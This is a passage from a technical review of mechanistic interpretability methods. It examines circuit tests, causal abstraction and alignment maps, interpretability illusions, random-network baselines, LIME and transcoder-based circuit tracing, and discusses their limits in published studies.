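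Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, took a statistical approach and tested six published circuits. Two were synthetic, which means that researchers had compiled a known program into the network's weights. The other four came from trained models. Besides the indirect-object and induction circuits, these were a circuit for completing documentation in computer code (docstrings) and one for giving a later year after "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". Each circuit faced three tests:

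1. **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse.
2. **Independence.** When researchers ablate the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
3. **Minimality.** Removing any of the circuit's connections should matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

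| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test, and the two that passed at least one came from toy models. The equivalence test is an odd measure, though, because it considers how often the circuit scores higher than the model but not by how much. It would fail a circuit that scored 3.55 on every prompt where the model scored 3.56, but pass one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half. The failures on independence and minimality are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the later-year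 circuit without making either less faithful. A pass on equivalence or independence is weaker evidence than a failure, because it means only that the test found no discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

The indirect-object and later-year circuits did well on easier tests, where they were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. But one result casts doubt on ablation as a test. When the replacement activations came from altered prompts, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the indirect-object circuit. This did not happen when the researchers set activations to zero.

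### Validation and identification

A circuit may pass its tests and still not support the claim that its discoverers make. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, distinguish validation from identification. A validation score, such as 87% faithfulness, records what happened when researchers intervened. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for this result to show that a particular mechanism was responsible. For a circuit, they list three such assumptions: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, the intervention does not activate a dormant one, and the chosen score captures the behaviour in question. A higher faithfulness score does not make any of these true. (Saliency tests rest on similar assumptions, such as that a grey patch is not itself evidence for some class.)

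Economists routinely state assumptions of this kind when they make causal claims. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same, and to name a finding that would count against each assumption. They audited ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions separately, and three did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the score separate from the assumptions.

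The sample is too small to show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. Some of the coding also seems harsh. Lin and Liu state that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. But Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads that take over when others are ablated, designed the completeness test to look for missed mechanisms, and reported that their circuit failed it. They tested the assumption thoroughly, even though they didn't give it a separate section.

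A larger audit of 30 papers also found none with a dedicated section, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have found none whatever the papers contained. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of an identification assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. The audits are good evidence that prominent papers can omit these assumptions. They are weak evidence about how many do, but the distinction itself does not depend on that number.

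### Testability and the wording of claims

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that causal and mechanistic studies state weakly or moderately falsifiable hypotheses more often than heatmap-based studies do, but that many causal and mechanistic claims still fall short. Intervening on a feature often changes several behaviours at once, or affects similar inputs differently, and researchers have not always said in advance which of these outcomes would count as failure.

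Studying the inside of a network doesn't solve this problem either. Leavitt and Morcos make the same complaint about single-neuron research as about saliency. One of their examples is a neuron in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers ablated the neuron, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before. The original observation was compatible with both this result and a large drop in performance. The claim that the network relied on the neuron to judge sentiment became testable only when someone predicted what ablation would do.

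Testability therefore depends on how precisely researchers state a claim, and premise 3 does not separate the two families of methods. "Covering these pixels will halve the score" is easier to refute than "this circuit handles names". Interventions inside a network do let researchers test more kinds of precise claims. For example, Wang and colleagues could predict that one group of heads sends a position to another, then check the prediction with two patches. No experiment on a saliency map of the input could have refuted that prediction, because the map does not show what one head sends to another.

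## Whether passing a causal test singles out one mechanism

If two incompatible explanations of a network both precisely predict the result of an intervention, the result supports both, even though at least one of them is false. Premise 4, that passing the test rules out convincing explanations that do not reflect the network, therefore depends on how many explanations pass.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) similarly call an explanation identifiable if no other meets the same criteria. They count two explanations as incompatible if both answer the same question in the same form but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

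### One swap, step by step

Causal abstraction sets a strict criterion for accepting an explanation. The researcher writes a simple algorithm and uses an alignment map to match each of its variables to part of the network's activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task on four shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs of shapes match or if neither does. One algorithm for the task is

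$$Y_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad Y_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad Z = [Y_1 = Y_2],$$

where each bracket is true or false and $Z$ is the answer. They also built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm. In its first hidden layer, four neurons stand for $Y_1$ and another four for $Y_2$. An interchange intervention is activation patching performed on the algorithm and the network in parallel:

1. Run both on a base input: triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so $Y_1$ is true, $Y_2$ is false and the answer is false.
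2. Run both on a source input: square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Now $Y_1$ is false and $Y_2$ is true, and the answer is false again.
3. In the algorithm, go back to the base input and set $Y_1$ to false, its value on the source input. Both variables are now false, so the answer becomes true.
4. In the network, go back to the base input and overwrite the four neurons for $Y_1$ with their values from the source run.
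5. Check whether the network also answers "true".

Neither input has the answer "true" on its own, so a network could not pass this check by copying the source's answer. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that come out right:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's}}{\text{all swaps tested}}.$$

With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, so each variable has 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs. The hand-built network passes the test on all of them. In a trained network, a variable is usually spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, a method from the same group, uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the activations so that a few of the new coordinates represent each variable.

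### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues chose a network small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and they trained it on XOR until it made no mistakes. They then searched for explanations in the two ways that researchers use on larger models.

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. When every possible circuit was run as a network of its own, 85 computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of these had 536 readings of its neurons as logic gates that agreed with the neurons' activations, for a total of 45,543.

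The other way is to begin with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". They found 159 alignment maps with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. At least 56 logical formulas for XOR would fit a network of this depth, so they left most of the candidates untested.

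These are the same two algorithms that a single patch distinguished in the earlier pair of hand-built networks, where the hidden units and their roles were known. This time the search could place a variable in any group of neurons, and it found locations where each algorithm passed. An intervention may settle a claim about a stated location but still not show which algorithm the network uses if the researcher can choose the location afterwards.

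The count of 85 circuits probably exaggerates the problem. Circuits didn't have to be minimal, so two that differ only by a harmless extra connection are counted separately. The 159 maps are harder to dismiss, because that count already leaves out redundant versions of the same map. But XOR is an easy test to pass. Apart from the added noise, it has only four inputs, which give sixteen pairs of base and source, compared with 6,561 for the task with shapes.

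As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. These medians leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment map, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The researchers skipped the densest circuits because there were too many circuits to check, so the true numbers are higher.

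Training one network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. A network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity for rival explanations. Language models may therefore have fewer explanations per task, since they do so many things, but they are also vastly larger, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Any of these can complete a circuit that starts in the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

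### Alignment maps that fit random networks

An alignment map doesn't have to be a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible function of a layer's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on this function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, at least for swaps between values that real inputs produce. The theorem has five assumptions:

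- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- No two inputs give the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the layers of the network in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

An example with XOR shows why such a map exists. Take any network that computes XOR and an algorithm that begins by computing "A or B". The map can recode a layer's activation as a pair made up of the value of "A or B" and a tag that identifies the input. Swapping the value 1 into the run on (0, 0) changes the algorithm's answer to 1, because "A and B" is still 0. No input produces the new pair, the value 1 with the tag for (0, 0), so the map can translate it back into any activation, including one that makes the network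 output 1. Every other swap either changes nothing or creates a new pair that the map can handle in the same way. The network therefore passes every test even if it never computes "A or B".

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, from rotations to reversible neural networks with up to eight layers, on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to name the indirect object, and the algorithm's one variable recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. On models with random weights, the non-linear maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% at every size. The algorithm could be aligned even with the two smallest models, which cannot do the task even after full training. This result goes beyond the theorem.

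This is the randomisation test applied to a causal method, and the method fails it, as Guided Backpropagation did. A causal analysis of an untrained language model still yields the result that the model runs the algorithm. The random network only passes on information about the prompt, and the map, itself a trained network, supplies the rest of the computation. A score of 100% with such a map is therefore no evidence about what a trained model has learned.

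Simpler maps did better on the randomisation test. The 410-million-parameter model begins to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. The eight-layer map scored close to 100% from the start, but maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. A linear map's result therefore depends on the trained weights, as the plain gradient's does among saliency methods.

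Restricting researchers to linear maps thus blocks the trivial result, but it assumes that networks store variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some features are stored nonlinearly, and Geiger and colleagues worry that the assumption is too restrictive to build into the theory. If the assumption is false for some variable, a linear search will miss a real mechanism, but without the restriction researchers will find mechanisms that the network does not have. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose an intermediate level of complexity for the maps.

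The choice of map also affects where a mechanism seems to be. In a small network trained on a version of the task with pairs, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, as if the network no longer held the variables there. With a non-linear map, the difference between layers disappeared. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the language model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

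A map can be tested on new content whatever the form of the representation. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. A map that had found a real variable for name order should work for any names. This is a single experiment, and a map trained on too few names might fail even if the variable exists, but the test is easy to run and would have exposed the problem.

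### A patch through a dormant pathway

Linear maps can also give a false result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. Only $h_3$ carries the signal. Now patch a single direction, the one that points equally along $h_1$ and $h_2$, from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The activation along this direction differs between the runs only because $h_1$ does, but the patch has to move both units together. It adds 2 to each:

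$$(1, 0, 1) \to (3, 2, 1), \qquad y = 2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5.$$

The patch produced the output of 5 by activating a unit that ordinarily does nothing, and $h_3$ still holds 1. A researcher would expect the same output if the direction stored the input.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task. The heads that steer attention away from the repeated name pass on a signal about which name came first. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find two directions for this signal. One was in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to play no significant part in the task. The other was in the residual stream, the running total of all earlier layers' outputs. Patching along either direction should make the model prefer the wrong name.

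| Patch at layer 8 | Fall in the score difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation did not reduce the model's preference for the right name, yet replacing only its component along one direction removed almost half of that preference. Most of the difference between the two prompts along this direction came from a part that cannot affect the MLP's output, and the rest of the direction turned this difference into an effect on the output. Many such combinations are possible because at least three quarters of the dimensions of an MLP's activation in GPT-2 small cannot affect its output. The residual-stream direction held up in further checks,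 so Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method, but they want evidence beyond the effect on the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the effect as a fact about how networks spread information across units. They also dispute the evidence. They would call an accuracy of 4.2% a failed search, since they routinely see far higher values, such as about 85% in a study of the language model Alpaca. They also argue that the fall in the score difference can mislead. If a model's probability for the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the measure falls by about 50%, although the model's behaviour has not changed. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute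 to one signal, and that three components that each shifted the score difference by half would reliably flip the answer.

The strongest part of the reply concerns the test for illusions, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues apply it to $h_3$ in the toy network, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal. The output falls from 5 to 1.8, so $h_3$ fails the test even though it is the right answer. But Wu and colleagues get 1.8 by patching with a vector shorter than one unit. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a unit vector, which gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic shows that it removes the loss. Even with rescaling, the test still cannot distinguish $h_3$ from the supposedly illusory direction in the toy network, because both give 5.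 The output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and every candidate reduces to that direction once the disconnected part is removed.

The toy network therefore cannot settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating its hidden layer would give the illusory direction the role of $h_3$. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the architecture. The comparison between one direction and the whole MLP also does not rely on the disputed test. If part of an activation seems to carry a signal and the whole does not, a researcher has good reason to doubt that the network normally uses that part. This may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model's output.

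Wu and colleagues make another criticism that applies well beyond this dispute. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that would change one fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, into another, and they fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that a direction fitted to a single pair only has to produce the source's answer, so it aligns the network with an algorithm that always returns that answer. This alignment doesn't explain how the model recalls facts.

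### When other components compensate

Ablation can fail in the opposite way and hide a mechanism that was active. For example, when researchers ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over their function. This is called self-repair, or the hydra effect.

Suppose a head adds $a = 3$ to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds $b = \max(0, 3 - a)$. Normally $b$ is 0, so the whole increase comes from the first head. If a researcher sets $a$ to 0, $b$ rises to 3 and the total stays the same, so the ablation suggests that the first head is irrelevant.

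Ordinary redundancy, as in the earlier example of $\min(1, a + b)$ with both variables at 1, gives the same result, but there both components were already active before the ablation. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher can hold $b$ at its normal value during the ablation. The score then falls from 3 to 0 in the network with a backup, where $b$ stays at 0, while the output doesn't change in the redundant network, where $b$ stays at 1. This is a better experiment than plain ablation, but the researcher has to know or guess which component is the backup.

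### Underspecification and overdetermination

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it had not corrected for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its examples include saliency maps and causal abstractions of random networks.

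The paper gives two reasons why several explanations may fit equally well. The first is underspecification, where the observations are too weak to rule out all but one explanation. This mainly affects attribution methods, probes and sparse autoencoders. The second is overdetermination, which mainly affects causal methods. Here the system contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

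This distinction might preserve part of the difference in kind between causal interventions and saliency explanations. One attribution score can fit two models that behave in opposite ways, as with $f_a$ and $f_b$. If a causal study instead finds two circuits because the network has two working circuits, both findings are true. The researcher would be wrong only to call either one "the" mechanism, and can correct this by reporting both.

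Underspecification and overdetermination are different failures and need different remedies, but both occur in causal methods and in saliency methods. A language model with random weights has no mechanism for finding indirect objects, so the perfect scores above show underspecification in a causal method rather than overdetermination. They came from a map flexible enough to fit anything. Saliency methods can also meet overdetermination. If a photograph shows two dogs and either would be enough for the label "dog", covering one of them leaves the score unchanged.

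### Simplicity and richer interventions

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several adequate explanations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend that interpretability researchers also use explanatory virtues such as simplicity. For example, a preference for simple alignment maps would reduce underspecification by excluding the eight-layer maps that fitted random models.

Causal testing helps less against overdetermination, as a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two units, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is "A or B". A circuit keeps some of the units and sets the others to 0. It does not account for interventions on the units it leaves out.

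| | Output on ordinary inputs | Output when $X = 0$ and $A$ is set to 1 | Output when $X = 0$ and $B$ is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ only | $X$ | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with $B$ only | $X$ | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | $X$ | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful on ordinary inputs. Choosing the simplest would rule out the only circuit that describes the whole system. It would also leave two equally simple circuits, with no reason to prefer either, because exchanging $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring sparse circuits did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account.

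A better remedy is to add interventions. The two in the last two columns of the table eliminate both small circuits. In general, if some candidate is exactly right, adding interventions can only shrink the set of candidates that pass. Interchange interventions include these two, since setting $A$ to 1 gives it the value it has when $X$ is 1. Testing with interchange interventions is therefore more demanding than checking faithfulness alone.

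But the 159 alignment maps for XOR had already passed every interchange intervention. The accuracy score evaluates each hypothesis separately, so a perfect score for one doesn't lower the score of another. In the table, whoever built the example knew where the two pathways were. In a language model, a pathway may be active on only some prompts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest using causal abstraction more strictly, by requiring researchers to account for all of the network's states and give causal grounds for leaving any component out.

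### Comparison with random networks

A more modest remedy is to run the same method on random networks and see whether it does as well. If $B$ is the number of random networks, and $k$ of them score at least as high as the trained one, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

A small $p$ means that a random network would rarely do as well. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since the smallest possible $p$ is then $1/21$, or about 0.048.

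The paper tries this on probes. At every layer of BERT, an early language model, a probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but not significantly better than at the same layer in 100 random versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than in the random versions only at the middle layers. The comparison isolates what training has added, so the other layers may still contain the information, much of which is present in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

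The eight-layer alignment maps would rightly fail this test, because random models score 100% with them and no trained model could score higher. Researchers can also randomise only some layers or use a partly trained model, and each version tests something different. But the paper calls this a low bar. The test rules out explanations that would fit any network, but two rival explanations of a trained network may both pass it.

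### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Perhaps nobody needs a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. The two posit different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use whichever is convenient. On this pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. Méloux and colleagues apply this view to the dispute over dormant pathways. Wu and colleagues can defend a direction because it predicts and controls the output, while Makelov and colleagues want to know what the network does when nobody intervenes.

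Sun and Toneva's comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia suggests that researchers can tell whether two models work the same way without choosing an explanation of either. To check their method, they took six known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They built 100 networks for each algorithm and compared the networks' activations. On the scale they used for GPT-2 and Pythia, where 1 means indistinguishable, pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The activations therefore contain evidence about the algorithm even where a search for a single correct description would fail.

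The analogy with mechanics is limited because the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations predict the same result for every experiment, whereas the circuit with only $A$ and the circuit with only $B$ predict different results when someone sets $A$ to 1. The choice between such explanations matters when someone intervenes where they differ. Suppose $A$ and $B$ each suffice to produce some harmful behaviour, and an engineer who has read that $A$ is the mechanism removes $A$. The behaviour continues through $B$, even though the published circuit was perfectly faithful.

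## Replacement models and whether results on them carry over

Premise 5 is that researchers' tests cover the replacement models and labels they use to report their results. A correct explanation of a replacement model may still be false of the network that the model imitates. Interpretability researchers had already met this problem with LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016.

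### A linear fit around one input

LIME explains a single output in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as the regions of a photograph.
2. Make many copies with random parts hidden, run the network on each, and record its score.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which parts are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Report the formula's coefficients as the importance of the parts.

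Every run in step 2 is an intervention on the real network, but the explanation comes from the formula. Suppose a photograph of a cat has two regions, the ears and the whiskers. One network outputs 1 only if both are visible, and another outputs 1 if either is. If all four possible copies get equal weight, the best linear fits are as follows:

| Visible regions | Network that needs both | Its fit | Network that needs either | Its fit |
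|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

Both fits give each region a coefficient of 0.5, so LIME would explain the two networks identically. Hiding the ears lowers the first network's output by 1 and the second's by 0, but the coefficients imply a drop of 0.5 for both. A user who sees only the coefficients cannot tell that they describe the formula correctly but both networks incorrectly.

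A more flexible formula would fit both networks perfectly, but it would still describe only how outputs depend on inputs. In mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, researchers train replacement models to imitate a network's intermediate steps as well as its output.

### How circuit tracing builds a replacement

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built replacements for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from Anthropic. They replaced the MLP layers with a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes a layer's input and predicts its output, so it imitates a step of the computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already used transcoders to trace circuits in smaller models. Ameisen and colleagues' version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that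 layer's MLP output and to all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the imitation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ to reduce the squared difference between the real and imitated outputs, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

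When the researchers ran the 18-layer model with every MLP replaced, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the rate on ordinary text is probably higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but it used different prompts, so the two figures are not comparable.

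To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for that one prompt. They fix the attention patterns, and the divisors that keep activations to a standard scale, at their values from the original model's run. They also add an error term to each transcoder output to make up the difference from the MLP's output. If an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the error term is 0.8. Every activation and output then matches the original exactly. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is right, because a transcoder that always output 0 would also match, with an error term of 5.

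With attention and scale fixed, each feature affects later features linearly. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is a gradient calculated with the non-linear parts held constant. These influences are the links of the prompt's attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. The researchers prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained, and group similar features by hand. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. Another leads from "Michael Jordan" to features for basketball.

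The graph does not show where error terms come from. In one example graph, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens, and the other 39% began at error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they could trace back only 37%. Error terms can also hide the whole mechanism. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

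The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns, because the replacement model holds them fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is what induction heads explain. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

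### Perturbing the original network

The exact match is guaranteed, so evidence for a graph has to come from interventions. Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation, often by reversing its sign, and inject the result into the original network. They then compare the effects on later features and on the output with those the graph implies.

For "36+59=", Haiku's graph had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment is good evidence that the paths are separate, but weaker evidence for any exact account of how the model calculates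 the last digit.

They also ran two broader checks. First, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects, where 1 is perfect agreement. Second, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original network, then compared all the activations. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, meaning they pointed in similar directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. This is a serious limitation because most of the interesting explanations involve steps many layers apart.

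These scores don't capture changes in where the model attends, which a perturbation might cause in normal use, because the researchers also froze the attention patterns in the original network. The correlation of 0.72 ignores signs, so a feature that suppressed another would count as a success even if the graph showed it promoting that feature.

Some of a graph's predictions are very unlikely to fail. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. With attention frozen, A's direct effect on B passes through fixed linear weights, so suppressing A is almost certain to lower B. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and regard the later effects on C and the word as the real test. In their case studies, they perturbed whole groups of features, usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change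 the answer. These choices make a graph's general outline easier to confirm but leave most of its individual links untested.

### The same output by a different mechanism

A transcoder may reproduce a layer's output in a way that the layer does not. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a one-layer network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. It uses two neurons per number:

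$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with 0. A transcoder trained on varied inputs found these neurons. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now also learned a feature that recognises $p$ and outputs it whole:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The network has no such mechanism, but the sparsity penalty favours the feature because only one feature is active on $p$ instead of three. The feature's output matches the network's on the training example $p$, but not when $p$ is perturbed. For example, let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. At $x = p$, the feature's input is $3 - 2 = 1$, so it correctly outputs $p$. If the first number falls to 0.9, the network outputs 0.9, 1 and 1 for the first three numbers. The feature's input also falls to 0.9, so it outputs 0.9 for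 all three (assuming no other feature is active).

Olah argues that such divergence is limited because each transcoder must reproduce the network's actual activations after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably have to be the same program. Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for differences in how the network and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input, removed the memorised feature in this example. Olah presents all of this as preliminary.

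Cross-layer transcoders weaken the limit, since one feature can write the results of several layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a small network built to compute "(a XOR b) and (c XOR d)". The network's first layer computes the two XORs and its second combines them. The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly, but it used features only in the first layer, which wrote the final answer directly from the inputs. The training objective favors this shortcut because it penalizes activating a second feature much more than letting an active feature write to another layer. An intervention can reveal the error, because changing the first layer's result changes the real network's answer, while the transcoder has no link from one to the other.

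With only 16 possible inputs, the transcoder could effectively use a lookup table, which would be much harder to do for ordinary text. But the researchers also found that the two kinds of transcoder led to conflicting explanations of how the model Gemma 2 completes a well-known software licence. The cross-layer version suggested pure memorisation, while the layer-by-layer version suggested general grammar with a memorised correction. Nobody knows which is right. Ameisen and colleagues had noted the same risk in their own method. On one prompt, the cross-layer version shortened the average path through the graph from 3.7 steps to 2.3. This makes the graph easier to read but may hide steps that the network takes.

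### How much depends on the dictionary

If features are the network's own units, different dictionaries trained on the same network should contain much the same ones. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from the larger one into the smaller. About a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one. Lin and Liu infer that no standard set of features exists and that the choice among sets is arbitrary. The missing third doesn't establish this, because a smaller autoencoder can leave out real features simply for lack of room. Leask and colleagues also found that features in the larger autoencoder could be broken down into combinations of features from the smaller one. This is a bigger problem for the idea that features are the network's own units, because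 it means neither set can be assumed to contain the basic ones.

Ameisen and colleagues ran into a similar problem with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Someone looking for a mechanism that produces "during" has to assemble it by hand from features whose specificity depends on the size of the transcoder.

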